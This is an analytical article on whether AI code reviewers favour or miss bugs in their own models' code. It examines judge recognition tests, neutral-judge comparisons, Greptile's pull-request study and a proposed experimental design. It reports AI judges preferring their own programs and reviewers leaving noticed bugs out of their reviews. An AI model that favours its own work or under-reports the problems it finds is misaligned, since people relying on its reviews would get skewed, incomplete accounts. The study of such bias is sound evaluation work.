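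The models made similar assumptions about one another. GPT-5.3-Codex was shown two programs, one by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and asked to identify the one by Opus. It was right only 7.8% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance. Gemini's programs nearly always had a docstring, a quoted description at the top of a function, and Opus's hardly ever did. GPT-5.3-Codex could tell the two styles apart but attributed the documented programs to Claude. That would have been a good guess for Claude Haiku, which documents 98% of its MBPP programs.

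Small mistakes in the prompt can make judges appear to recognize who wrote the code. An earlier version of this last test listed the two authors' names in the same order as their programs. Judges scored between 86% and 99% in eight of ten runs, and the researchers discarded the results.

### The neutral judge's choices

In the self-preference test, each model judged which of two programs was better without information about their authors. The prompt included instructions to put correctness first and to ignore docstrings, comments and formatting unless they affected correctness.

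Models X and Y both judge the same pairs of their own programs, and so does a neutral judge Z. If P(X | Z) is the share of pairs in which Z chooses X's program, then

X's self-preference = P(X | X) − P(X | Z)

Y's self-preference = P(X | Z) − P(X | Y)

Adding the two gives P(X | X) − P(X | Y). The neutral judge cancels out of the sum, so it affects only how the total is divided between X and Y. A preference that all three judges share, such as a justified preference for X because it writes better programs, cancels out of both differences and their sum.

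Here are the results on MBPP. The first three columns of figures show how often each judge chose the first model's program.

| First and second model | First model's choice | Neutral judge's choice | Second model's choice | First model's self-preference | Second model's self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and DeepSeek (neutral: Gemini) | 75.2% | 63.4% | 64.2% | +11.8 | −0.8 |
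| Claude Haiku and Gemini (neutral: DeepSeek) | 45.9% | 48.6% | 45.9% | −2.7 | +2.7 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek (neutral: Claude Haiku) | 66.3% | 72.9% | 61.6% | −6.7 | +11.4 |
| GPT-5 and DeepSeek (neutral: Gemini) | 70.9% | 70.5% | 71.8% | +0.4 | −1.3 |

Claude Haiku's preference for its own programs over DeepSeek's is the only clear case. The preference was almost unchanged (a combined 11.4 points instead of 11.0) on pairs where both programs passed the tests or both failed, so Claude wasn't simply better at spotting DeepSeek's errors.

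In the third row, DeepSeek's apparent self-preference of 11.4 points depends on the choice of neutral judge. DeepSeek chose Gemini's program over its own in 61.6% of pairs, and it appears to favour itself only because the neutral judge, Claude Haiku, chose Gemini's programs even more often. The combined figure for that row is 4.7 points, which isn't statistically significant.

Claude's strong preference for Gemini's programs also suggests that it favored its own because they were documented. When only one program in a pair had a docstring, Claude chose that program 84% of the time when comparing its own code with DeepSeek's, and 76% of the time as a neutral judge between Gemini and DeepSeek. Gemini, as a neutral judge between Claude and DeepSeek, chose the documented program 70% of the time. Claude showed no preference for its own programs over Gemini's, which are also documented.

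Therefore, much of Claude's apparent self-preference is probably a preference for documented code, and that preference happens to favour Claude. The remaining 8-point gap between 84% and 76% isn't evidence of favouritism, because the two figures come from different pairs of programs.

Even the combined figure can reflect a stylistic preference. If X writes docstrings and prefers code that has them, while Y does neither, each will choose its own programs more often than the other model chooses them. The sum will then be positive even if neither model's choices depend on who wrote the code. A neutral judge helps only if its preferences are close to a fair judge's.

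These results give little support to the idea, which Panickssery and colleagues proposed for summaries, that models prefer their own work because they recognize it. Claude could tell its own programs from DeepSeek's, and it preferred its own. But GPT-5 correctly identified its own programs against DeepSeek's 79% of the time, and its self-preference was only 0.4 points.

### Code without docstrings or chosen names

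To see whether style explained the results, *Style, Not Self* put every program into a standard form. A script removed docstrings, comments and type hints (notes on what kind of data a function takes), replaced local names with `v0`, `v1` and so on, and standardised the layout. Applied to the faulty `longest_run`, it would give this:

```python
def longest_run(v0):
    v1 = 0
    v2 = 1
    for v3 in range(1, len(v0)):
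        if v0[v3] == v0[v3 - 1]:
            v2 += 1
        else:
            v1 = max(v1, v2)
            v2 = 1
    return v1
```

The function still returns 1 for `[1, 2, 2]`. In the experiment, too, the standardised programs passed and failed the same tasks as before.

With these programs, Claude's self-preference against DeepSeek fell from 11.8 points to −1.1, and no model showed a statistically significant self-preference. GPT-5's accuracy at picking its own program over Grok's fell from 82% to 45%, roughly what guessing would give.

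This result suggests that Claude's preference depended on features that a script can strip out, but the comparison changes the set of pairs as well as the style. Putting the code in standard form made 72 of the pairs by Claude and DeepSeek identical, so the study left them out. Nearly all of those had differed only in comments, names and layout, so any preference between them must have come from such features. If most of Claude's 11.8 points came from those pairs, its preference on the other 184 may have been small from the start. Judging the same 184 pairs in their original form would show how much the standard form contributed.

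Standardising code can also remove real quality. In the original `longest_run`, the names `best` and `run` help a reader notice that the last run never reaches `best`. The mistake is harder to see when the names are `v1` and `v2`. A team choosing between two working programs may have good reason to prefer the one with clear names and an accurate description, and removing these from a test means treating that preference as only a matter of style.

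The new names can also affect the judgment. Moon and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash judged Python programs more harshly when their variables had random one-letter names, and more favourably when the random names had two or more letters. Much of this effect should cancel in a forced choice, where both programs get the same kind of names, but it could change the verdict when a model reviews a single program.

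The procedure also can't distinguish a general preference for docstrings from favouritism that relies on docstrings to recognise the model's own code, because it removes both. Claude's choices as a neutral judge are better evidence of a general preference. A more direct test would add equally good docstrings to DeepSeek's programs and leave Claude's unchanged.

Standardising code doesn't fully hide which model wrote it. A simple classifier trained to tell the models' code apart identified the author in 99% of the original pairs by Claude and DeepSeek, and in 65% of the pairs that remained after standardising. For GPT-5's programs, it was still right at least 93% of the time. The models in the experiment didn't use these remaining traces, but a model trained to recognise its own code might. The MBPP programs were also short, averaging between 7 and 20 lines per model, and longer programs give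 their author more chances to leave recognisable structure that renaming doesn't change.

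## Pull requests from working repositories

Pull requests from real projects contain natural bugs, which the writer introduced while trying to complete a task. The reviewer can read the whole repository, and researchers can test the same review tools that programmers use.

The drawback is that coding agents aren't assigned to projects at random; each team chooses an agent and uses it on its own kind of project. Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, sampled pull requests by five coding agents, and only 62 of the 958 repositories in their collection had work by more than one agent. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) adds that agents fit into programmers' work in different ways, which affects the tasks they get. Comparing Claude's pull requests with Codex's therefore also means comparing two sets of projects.

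Having both models review the same pull requests removes differences in general difficulty, but the comparison can still be biased. Suppose programmers used Claude Code mostly for web pages and Codex mostly for databases, and that GPT was the better reviewer of web pages and Opus of databases. Each model would then outperform the other at reviewing the other's code, even if authorship made no difference.

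### Greptile's 1,000 pull requests

Greptile, which sells AI code review, published the best-known field comparison and released a feature based on the result a day later. Caridad (2026), in *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, collected 500 pull requests by Claude Code and 500 by Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each reviewed every pull request three times, using the review commands built into Claude Code and Codex. A language model then compared their comments with about 1,500 verified comments. The table shows average recall on high-severity bugs, with averages added.

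| Reviewer | Claude Code's pull requests | Codex's pull requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 60.0% | 53.7% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 50.5% | 56.3% |
| Average | 61.0% | 52.1% | 56.6% |

Cross-model reviews found 57.9% of the bugs on average, 2.6 points more than same-model reviews, which found 55.3%. The difference between the two sets of code was much larger, at 8.9 points.

The post says that both models find more bugs in the other model's code than in their own. This is true of GPT, whose recall was 11.5 points higher on Claude's code than on Codex's, but Opus also had higher recall on Claude's code. The figures support a narrower claim, that GPT found slightly more bugs than Opus in Claude's code and Opus found slightly more than GPT in Codex's.

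The chart may have Opus's two figures swapped. Reversing them would make everything in the post consistent, with a cross-model lead of 8.9 points and a difference of 2.6 between the two sets. Caridad gives these numbers only in the chart, so the rest of the post doesn't show whether they were swapped. The calculations below use the figures as they appear in the table.

Caridad reports no confidence intervals. If the recall figures cover all 1,500 bugs, split evenly between the two sets, and the reviewers differ on a third of them, the standard error of the lead would be roughly 1.5 points, so a lead of 2.6 could be due to chance. If only half of the bugs were of high severity, the standard error would be about 2 points. Averaging three reviews reduces the error somewhat, while having several bugs in the same pull request or project increases it. In the contest-problem experiment by Xiang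 and colleagues, the same two models did 1.7 points better in same-model pairs, which could also be due to chance.

### Whose bugs are on the list?

Caridad identified real bugs from the tone of replies to comments, the ratio of upvotes to downvotes, and the history of later changes to the code. This method favours bugs that a reviewer had already found and a programmer recognised as real, so bugs that nobody noticed were very unlikely to be included.

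The post doesn't say who wrote the original comments. Some may well come from Greptile's own reviewer, since Greptile's *Changelog* (2026) describes collecting replies, reactions and follow-up commits for that reviewer's comments. According to Caridad, the reviewer usually runs on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's undated customer story, *Greptile builds truly agentic code review with Claude Agent SDK*, names Claude Opus 4.5.

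If a Claude model found most of the bugs, the list favours Opus. An equal advantage on both sets of code would not change the cross-model lead. But a Claude reviewer would also miss bugs that arise from Claude's blind spots. With those bugs missing from the list, Opus would seem better at reviewing Claude's code than it is, and the true lead would be larger than 2.6 points. A list that came mostly from GPT's comments would likewise omit bugs that arise from GPT's blind spots.

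It is also uncertain who wrote the code. Caridad relied on credit lines in commits, tags in titles, and branch names that start with `codex/`. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, did not accept a branch name alone, because users can choose any name. This rule was the main reason they set aside 1.7 million of 4.6 million candidate pull requests. A Codex label also doesn't show which GPT model wrote the code, so some of the "same-model" reviews may have paired GPT-5.5 with an older GPT model.

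Caridad doesn't mention hiding these labels from the reviewers, so they could have seen who wrote the code. However, stating the author had little effect in the experiments that tested it directly.

### Telling GPT to comment more

At first, GPT posted one or two comments per review, while Opus posted seven or eight. GPT's recall was very low, though the post gives no figure. Caridad then told GPT to aim for 7 to 10 comments, and its recall recovered.

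GPT had often found the bugs that were missing from its reviews. In one example, it identified a deadlock in a function called `batchSet`, where operations block one another indefinitely. It then spent most of its reasoning on another problem and left the deadlock out of the review. With extra guidance, it reported both. Caridad blames the instructions in OpenAI's review command, which lead GPT to report very selectively. Trębacz and colleagues had trained earlier Codex reviewers to keep false alarms low.

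The two reviewers' similar average recall is therefore partly a result of Caridad's tuning, and is not evidence that they are equally skilled. The tuning's effect on the cross-model lead should mostly cancel out, because the new instruction applied to both sets of code. Some effect could remain if, for example, one set had more bugs per pull request and so gained more from extra comments.

The study also reports no false-alarm rate. A reviewer that has to write at least seven comments may invent problems to reach the target. Caridad notes that Opus's broad style of review produces false positives but doesn't count them for either model.

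### Do models miss the kinds of bug they write?

Caridad's explanation for the result is that a model tends to miss the kinds of bug it writes most often. The post gives each category's share of the bugs and each reviewer's recall in that category.

| Category | Share of Claude's bugs | Share of Codex's bugs | Opus's recall | GPT's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing behaviour | 35.1% | 24.2% | 63.3% | 69.0% |
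| Semantic intent | 21.4% | 27.4% | 40.4% | 33.9% |
| Error handling | 18.4% | 22.6% | 59.4% | 55.2% |
| Security | 9.4% | 6.7% | 68.4% | 72.4% |
| Performance | 5.0% | 7.5% | 57.1% | 51.1% |
| Contract and schema | 4.7% | 5.2% | 46.6% | 50.2% |
| User interface | 4.3% | 3.6% | 57.9% | 59.3% |
| Build breakage | 1.7% | 2.8% | 58.8% | 82.4% |

Taken literally, the claim is wrong for Claude. Claude's most common kind of bug is missing behaviour, and Opus has its second-highest recall on bugs of that kind. Both reviewers do worst on semantic intent, which suggests that those bugs are simply hard to find.

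Comparing the two models also supports the claim. In six of the eight categories, the model that writes more bugs of that kind also catches fewer of them. The exceptions are contract and schema bugs and build breakages, which are both rare. Build breakages would make up only about 34 of the 1,500 bugs.

But the categories explain little of the cross-model lead. Suppose each reviewer's recall depended only on the category, and not on who wrote the bug. Multiplying each category's share by the reviewer's recall and adding up the results gives these predictions:

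| Reviewer | Claude's bugs, predicted | Codex's bugs, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 56.8% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.3% | 54.2% |

The predicted cross-model lead is 0.6 points, less than a quarter of the observed 2.6. The mix of categories predicts only 2.5 points of the 8.9-point gap between the two sets of code. The rest must come from differences within the categories, such as how subtle each bug is, or from chance. Shared blind spots could still be narrower than these categories. For example, "error handling" covers many different mistakes, and a model might repeatedly make and miss just one of them.

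### Sending code to the other model

Greptile's new feature, Model Inversion, detects which coding agent wrote a pull request and sends it to a model from the other company. Greptile calls the feature experimental.

Most teams would gain less than the 2.6-point lead, which is measured against having each model review its own code. With equal amounts of code from each writer, a team that used Opus for every review would find 56.9% of the bugs, and a team that chose the reviewer according to the writer would find 57.9%. That is a gain of 1 point, or about 4 if the chart has Opus's figures reversed. Greptile claims that its reviewer caught 20% more bugs in internal evaluations when it could write and run tests.

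Greptile had earlier defended using the same model to write and review code. In May 2025, its co-founder noticed that Devin, a coding agent that used the same language models as Greptile's reviewer, was opening more pull requests than any human user. Gupta (2025), in *AI Code Review*, argued that such a reviewer still looks at the code afresh, because each call to a model starts with no memory of the last. He also pointed out that the two products take their models through different steps. Both arguments serve the company's interest in selling AI review, which Gupta disclosed.

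### Other records that name writer and reviewer

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found 248,641 public pull requests in which one AI product wrote the code and the same or another AI product reviewed it. They counted review comments but had no list of real bugs.

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request, own product's code | Comments per pull request, other products' code |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 |
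| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 |
| Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Three of the four reviewers commented more on their own product's code, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were lenient towards it. However, a small number of pull requests with many comments account for most of the difference. Unlike in Greptile's study, the reviewers also saw different pull requests, so their own products' changes may have been longer or buggier. Copilot can also run models from several companies, so when it reviews its own code, one company's model may be reviewing another's work.

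In a study from OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers changed the code in response to 46% of the Codex reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 53% of its comments on human-written ones. The reviewer also found a smaller share of previously identified bugs in Codex's code than in human code. These results cover only one reviewer, which is one row of the two-by-two table, so Codex's bugs may be hard for every reviewer to find. Trębacz and colleagues also suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in difficulty.

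Review by the same product can still be useful. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that Devin's reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each pull request Devin writes, about 58% of them severe. Yan works for Cognition, which makes Devin, and gives no figures for a different reviewer.

*A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) covers a smaller record from one software team, with 18 pieces of work and 154 confirmed defects. Two to four models reviewed each piece. Claude Opus wrote some of the code and reviewed it in separate sessions. It missed defects that other models caught, but it was the only reviewer to find six of the confirmed defects. A Claude model helped draft the list of confirmed defects, which could favour Opus. Nearly all of the list came from the reviewers' own findings.

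Stone recommends using models from different providers, because average coverage of the defects rises from 33.6% with one provider to 57.1% with two. These figures exaggerate the benefit because they count a defect as missed even if the provider's model never reviewed the work that contained it. For example, Google's Gemini found 6 of the 39 defects in the work it reviewed, but the calculation treats this as 6 of 154. Stone also has no repeated reviews by the same model, so it's unclear from the data whether a second provider adds more than a second review by the first.

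### A blogger's test on short programs

In August 2026, the blogger clementzach published a small experiment in which two inexpensive models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, reviewed their own and each other's code. The revised post still refers to three providers in places, but the experiment has only these two. The models wrote programs for the roughly 400 tasks in MBPP+. Each then reviewed all the programs twice, once with instructions to be cautious and once with instructions to be creative.

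The main analysis covers 535 reviews of buggy programs, or only about 134 programs at four reviews each. After controlling for the writer, the reviewer and the instructions, the odds of detecting a bug were 32% lower when the same model wrote and reviewed the code (p = 0.001). In the fitted regression, this is a difference of about 8 percentage points in recall. The post reports overall recall of 12.1%, but the regression implies about 30%, so at least one of the post's figures is wrong or comes from another version of the data.

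Even if the 8-point difference is real, it may only reflect which tasks each reviewer had failed. The blogger didn't adjust for this, though the hidden tests had already shown which model solved each task.

Using a different model as the reviewer also made no detectable difference to the final code. After the reviewers tried to fix the bugs they reported, the share of wrong programs was about the same for same-model and cross-model pairs (p = 0.87). Reviews seldom changed whether a program worked. However, fewer programs were wrong after GPT's reviews than after Gemini's, whichever model had written the programs.

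## An experiment that separates reviewing skill from self-preference

Researchers have mostly tested the explanations for a missed bug one at a time. A single experiment could combine their methods so that each step rules out a rival explanation.

### Programs and solve rates

Four models, two from each of two companies, write programs for the same set of tasks. Hidden tests sort the programs into correct and wrong. Using the same tasks avoids a problem in Greptile's comparison, where Claude's and Codex's bugs came from different projects. With two models per company, the experiment can distinguish a model's preference for its own code from a preference for its family's code. *Play Favorites* estimated the two separately and found both in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they rated ordinary text.

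The experiment uses only bugs that occurred naturally, because bugs planted by a model can't be used to find that model's own blind spots. It also keeps the correct programs, so that a reviewer who is merely strict isn't mistaken for a skilled one.

Before reviewing starts, each model attempts every task another 20 times to measure its solve rate on that task. These attempts have to be separate from the programs under review. Otherwise each buggy program would also count as a failed attempt by the model that wrote it, and every model would seem less able on the tasks its buggy programs came from.

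If a model solves a task half the time, estimating its solve rate from 20 attempts gives a standard error of 11 percentage points, compared with 22 from 5 attempts. An analysis can adjust only for the difficulty it has measured, so any difficulty that an imprecise solve rate misses can look like an effect of a model reviewing its own code.

### Blind reviews of every program

Each of the four models then reviews every program in a fresh session. It sees the task description and the code but not the author's name, so the code's style is the only clue to who wrote it. As in the two-by-two table, having every reviewer judge every writer's bugs largely removes the effect of general difficulty.

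Each program needs its own review session. *AMEL* (2026), which tested 12 models, reports that earlier messages in a conversation shift a model's later judgments. A reviewer that has just approved ten programs may therefore judge the eleventh differently than it would in a new session.

The reviewer gives a verdict, then a number from 0 to 100 for how likely the program is to be wrong. The experimenters use these numbers to calculate AUROC, which doesn't depend on the reviewer's threshold for calling a program wrong. After the verdict, they send a second message asking for an input on which the program fails. Running the program on that input shows whether the reviewer found a real bug. Because the request comes after the verdict, it can't make the verdict stricter.

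### Three changes of presentation

The reviewers judge a subset of the programs again, with the same code but one other thing changed. Because the code is the same, skill and blind spots can't be the cause of a consistent change in their verdicts.

In the label arm, each program appears with the reviewer's own name, another model's name and, as a control, a made-up name.

In the own-turn arm, the program appears as the reviewer's previous reply, which contains only code and no claim that it works. In the control, the user supplies the program in a conversation of the same length. The own-turn arm must include programs that the reviewer actually wrote, since *Self-Attribution Bias* found the largest effect on those.

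In the style arm, a script removes comments and standardises names and layout. This can make any bug harder to see, so the experiment tests whether the same-model interaction shrinks.

All the arms should run over the same few days in shuffled order. *Style, Not Self* ran some of its recognition tests on original code and standardised code six months apart, and by then two of the models had been withdrawn and others might have been updated.

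### Matching bugs by the tests they fail

A solve rate describes a whole task, but two bugs in the same task can differ greatly. To compare similar bugs, the experimenters pair wrong programs by two different models when both programs fail the same tests.

Suppose `longest_run` has ten tests and model A's version fails the four in which the longest run comes last. If model B's version fails the same four, it probably has the same mistake, even if its code looks different.

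Nogueira and colleagues give a statistic for the overlap. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, and both fail O of them, then

E = F₁ × F₂ / T

V = F₁ × F₂ × (T − F₁) × (T − F₂) / (T² × (T − 1))

Z = (O − E) / √V

E is the overlap expected by chance and V is its variance. In the example, E is 1.6 and V is 0.64, so sharing all four failures gives a Z of 3, while sharing two gives only 0.5. The experimenters could require a Z of at least 2 and use exact matches where they exist. If a program fails every test, V is zero and Z is undefined, which makes sense because failing every test reveals little about the program's particular mistake.

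If model A never checks the end of a list, it will miss the bug in both programs of the pair. A good match therefore rules out both shared blind spots and difficulty as explanations. This matching is stricter than the Evaluator Quality Baseline of Roytburg and colleagues, whose main test requires only that both answers be wrong.

Matching discards the bugs that only one model writes, which are the most likely to reveal a blind spot that another reviewer lacks. The experiment therefore needs matched bugs to test for self-preference and unmatched bugs to measure blind spots. Someone should also read a sample of the matched pairs, because different mistakes can make code fail the same tests.

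### The regression

A logistic regression estimates all these influences together. For the wrong programs, it has the form

log odds of rejection = a + reviewer + writer + task + b × solve rate + c × same model

The odds are the probability of rejection divided by the probability of acceptance, so a recall of 80% gives odds of 4 to 1. Taking the logarithm keeps the predicted probabilities between 0% and 100%. The terms have these meanings:

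- *a* is the starting level, from which the other terms add or subtract.
- The reviewer term is how readily a model rejects wrong programs in general, through either skill or strictness.
- The writer term is how easy a model's bugs are for every reviewer to catch.
- The task term is how easy the bugs in a task are to catch, whoever wrote them.
- *b* is how much a reviewer's chance of catching a bug rises with its own solve rate on the task.
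- *c* is the change that remains when the writer and reviewer are the same model.

In the first worked example, A caught 40% of bugs on tasks it solved 10% of the time and 80% on tasks it solved 90% of the time, which gives a *b* of about 2.2. If the near-zero correlation that Gu and colleagues found holds for current models, *b* will be close to zero and adjusting for solve rate will change little.

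A value of *c* is hard to interpret until it is converted to percentage points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a comparison of AI and human reviews of scientific papers, does this by calculating the probability with and without the coefficient. A *c* of −0.2 lowers recall from 57% to 52%, but only from 90% to 88%.

The same regression on the correct programs gives a *c* for false alarms. If *c* is negative for both wrong and correct programs, the reviewer has a higher threshold for rejecting its own code. If *c* is negative only for the wrong programs, the reviewer is worse at detecting bugs in its own code.

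Several reviewers judge each program, and each task supplies several programs, so the verdicts aren't independent. A model can account for this by giving each task and each program a random intercept, meaning its own level of difficulty drawn from a bell curve. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) includes short code for this type of model.

Estimating *c* separately for each model is also worthwhile. In *Play Favorites*, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers while Llama 3 8B underrated its own, and a single average would partly hide both effects.

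Adjusting for solve rate can also remove part of the effect of a shared blind spot from *c*. If A overlooks the ends of lists, it will often fail tasks that depend on them, so its solve rate on those tasks will be low. When A then misses its own bugs there, the solve-rate term can account for the misses, leaving *c* close to zero even though a reviewer without the blind spot would catch more of the bugs.

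The experimenters should therefore report *c* both with and without the solve-rate term. A fall in *c* after the adjustment doesn't show that general skill was the whole cause. The adjustment has less effect on the estimate of self-preference, since partiality during review doesn't change how often a model solves a task.

### What each explanation predicts

The next table uses invented numbers for two equally good models. The column for limited skill reuses the earlier recall figures of 44% on a model's own bugs and 60% on the other model's.

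In the blind-spot column, a model's blind spot covers 20% of its own bugs and 5% of the other model's. The model catches none of the bugs in its blind spot and 60% of the rest, so its recall is 48% on its own bugs and 57% on the other model's.

In the last two columns, a model catches 60% of bugs normally and 54% when either the code's style or its presentation leads it to treat the code as its own. All figures are in percentage points of recall.

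| Measurement | Limited skill | Shared blind spot | Self-preference prompted by style | Self-preference prompted by a label or own turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-model interaction, fresh session without names | −16 | −9 | −6 | 0 |
| The same, on tasks with similar solve rates | 0 | −9 to 0 | −6 | 0 |
| The same, on matched bugs | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| The same, in standardised style | −16 | −9 | 0 | 0 |
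| Change when the code is presented as the reviewer's own | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

The first row can't distinguish the first three explanations, because only the size of the gap differs between them and nobody knows the sizes in advance. It would also miss the last kind of self-preference, for which *Self-Attribution Bias* provides evidence. A team whose agent reviews its own work in the original conversation would be exposed to that kind.

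Limited skill and a shared blind spot are the hardest explanations to tell apart, since adjusting for solve rate may remove the effects of both. One further check is to look at tasks the reviewer usually solves. If it still misses a particular mistake on these tasks, both in its own programs and in matching programs by others, a narrow blind spot is more likely than a general lack of skill.

Real reviewers may combine several of these patterns. Suppose the interaction is −12 points at first, −7 on tasks with similar solve rates and −3 on matched bugs. Self-preference could then account for about 3 points, and the style arm would test whether those depend on features a script can remove. The other 9 points can't be divided cleanly between skill and blind spots. Part of the drop may also come from the matched bugs being a different set from the full collection.

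### How many bugs?

The 2.6-point cross-model lead in Caridad's figures for Greptile is a realistic effect size for the experiment to target. The two-by-two formula gives this lead by halving a double difference of (62.0 + 53.7) − (60.0 + 50.5) = 5.2 points.

Experimenters usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. In a two-sided test at the usual 5% threshold, this requires the effect to be at least 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). For an effect of 5.2 points, the standard error can therefore be at most 5.2 / 2.8 = 1.857 points, or 0.01857 as a proportion.

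Suppose first that each of the four cells contains different bugs. With recall *p* and *n* bugs, the variance of a cell's recall is *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*. At a recall near 50%, this is 0.25 / *n*, and the four cells together have a variance of 1 / *n*. Therefore

n = 1 / 0.01857² ≈ 2,900 bugs per cell

That makes 11,600 bugs in all. Having both reviewers judge the same bugs is far more efficient. Each bug then scores +1 if only the first reviewer catches it, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if they agree. If they disagree on 30% of bugs, the variance of these scores is about 0.30. The double difference subtracts one writer's average score from the other's, so its variance is 0.60 / *n*, and

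n = 0.60 / 0.01857² ≈ 1,740 bugs per writer

For one pair of models, the experiment needs about 1,700 bugs from each writer, or roughly 3,500 in total. Each reviewer reviews every bug once, which makes roughly 7,000 reviews.

The 30% disagreement rate is an assumption, though existing results are close to it. In the Django experiment by Shen and colleagues, Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort disagreed on 12 of 55 wrong patches, or 22%. In Song's experiment, Claude and GPT-5.4 disagreed on 50 of 150 planted errors, or 33%. The required number of bugs per writer rises in proportion to the disagreement rate, from about 1,160 at 20% to 2,320 at 40%.

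If Greptile's 1,500 bugs were split evenly between the writers, they would fall well short of this. With one review each and 30% disagreement, they would give 80% power only for a double difference of about 8 points or more.

The calculation also assumes that the bugs are independent. Ten bugs from the same task may amount to only two or three independent ones. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error for a reading test tripled after accounting for questions that shared a passage. With a standard error that large, an experiment would need nine times as many bugs to reach the same precision. Comparing two reviewers on the same bug removes some of this dependence, but it is still better to draw the bugs from many tasks, with only a few from each. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can estimate power by simulation when shared difficulty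 makes the results correlated.

Finding enough natural bugs may be the main expense. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, 10 of Claude's 116 drafts failed. At that rate, finding 1,740 bugs would take about 20,000 drafts and cost about $4,600, at their 23 cents per draft. Codex failed more often, so its share would take about 6,100 drafts and cost $1,200. The 7,000 reviews would cost only about $660, at the 9 cents that Shen and colleagues paid for an Opus review at medium effort.

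Matching further increases the number of bugs needed. If a third of the bugs have a match, the experiment has to start with three times as many. Experimenters who can't collect that many could design the study to detect only larger effects, since detecting a double difference of 10 points takes only about 470 bugs per writer.

The three presentation arms can be smaller because each reviewer serves as its own control. If changing the presentation alters 15% of verdicts, detecting a 5-point drop in a reviewer's recall on its own bugs also takes about 470 programs. Testing whether the drop is larger for its own bugs than for another model's would take about 940 programs from each writer.

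### Errors in the tests and labels

Running several trusted human solutions against the tests exposes many that are too strict, and adding inputs helps with tests that are too weak. People who haven't seen the verdicts should then check the labels against written rules.

Researchers should check every label, or a random sample, not just those that reviewers dispute. Shen and colleagues point out that if only the disputed labels are rechecked, corrections can only favour the reviewers.

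Their study also shows how a software error can distort the selection of bugs. Their label check missed failures that Django lists only at the end of its log, so they replaced three patches that belonged in the sample. The three Claude models later reviewed those patches at every effort setting and accepted them in all 27 reviews. One of the patches was correct under the revised labels, but the other two were wrong. Rerunning the tests with a second, independent script would guard against this kind of labeling error.

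### Memorised solutions

The simplest way to avoid memorised solutions is to use tasks released after the training cutoff of every model in the experiment, as Xiang and colleagues did. If older tasks are unavoidable, a memory test can identify the solutions a model has memorised, but it should be repeated several times because a single run misclassifies some of them.

Models can also memorize bugs. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan and Devanbu, 2026) checked whether buggy and fixed versions of the same code appeared in training data. Models completing this code reproduced the buggy lines far more often than the fixes, especially if the training data had contained the bug. Familiarity might lead a model to write a bug and later accept it in review. New tasks reduce this risk but can't remove it, because a new program may still need old code that is often misused.

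### Repeated runs

A reviewer may give different verdicts on the same program. Repeating reviews reduces this noise, but with diminishing returns. In an example by Miller, where difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, a second run cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

Repeating reviews helps less if verdicts are stable. When Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat 20 reviews at high effort, no verdict changed, but with so few repeats, the true rate of change could still be as high as 16%. The experimenters could start by repeating a few hundred reviews. If few verdicts change, the money is better spent on new bugs. Repeated reviews of the same bug don't increase the sample size, which is the number of bugs.

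Setting the model's temperature to zero makes its answers less random, but it is not a good substitute. Miller warns that it can change the model's average score as well as its consistency, and can even increase the variation between questions.

### Equal reviewing effort

Asking every reviewer for one verdict per program avoids the unequal numbers of comments that affected Greptile's test. All reviewers should also have the same tools, time limit and instructions.

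Effort settings are harder to equalise, because "high" at one company need not mean the same as "high" at another. A constant difference between reviewers matters little, since the reviewer term accounts for most of it. Running the experiment at two effort settings would show whether the same-model interaction depends on effort.

Effort may also vary from one program to the next. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches in Shen and colleagues' study without any recorded thinking, 6 of them wrong. If a model thinks less about code that looks like its own, self-preference may work through that reduced thinking. The experimenters should record how much each reviewer thinks but leave this out of the main regression, because adjusting for it could remove the effect they are looking for.

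### Preregistration

With four models, three arms and several ways to match bugs, at least one comparison is likely to be statistically significant by chance. Before the reviews begin, the experimenters should publish the main comparison, the matching rule, the reasons for excluding a program and the planned number of bugs. The other comparisons then need a correction for multiple tests.

The plan can still let the experimenters adjust the number of bugs if they guessed wrong about how often two reviewers disagree. They could measure the disagreement rate without learning which reviewer did better on whose code. Shen and colleagues' plan similarly let them extend their sample after a blinded look at the first 30 wrong patches.

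Shen and colleagues listed 19 departures from their plans. They never filed the plan for Sonnet and Haiku with a public registry and replaced its hypotheses after seeing the data, so they labelled all results from that plan exploratory.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two other precautions that would suit this experiment. One is a null test, in which the same reviewer judges the same programs twice under identical conditions. If the analysis finds an effect of presentation between those two runs, the analysis is flawed.

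The other is to decide in advance what size of effect would be too small to matter. Suppose the experimenters choose 3 points. A 95% confidence interval from −2 to +1 would support the claim that self-preference is negligible in these conditions, while an interval from −8 to +4 would be inconclusive, even though neither result is statistically significant.
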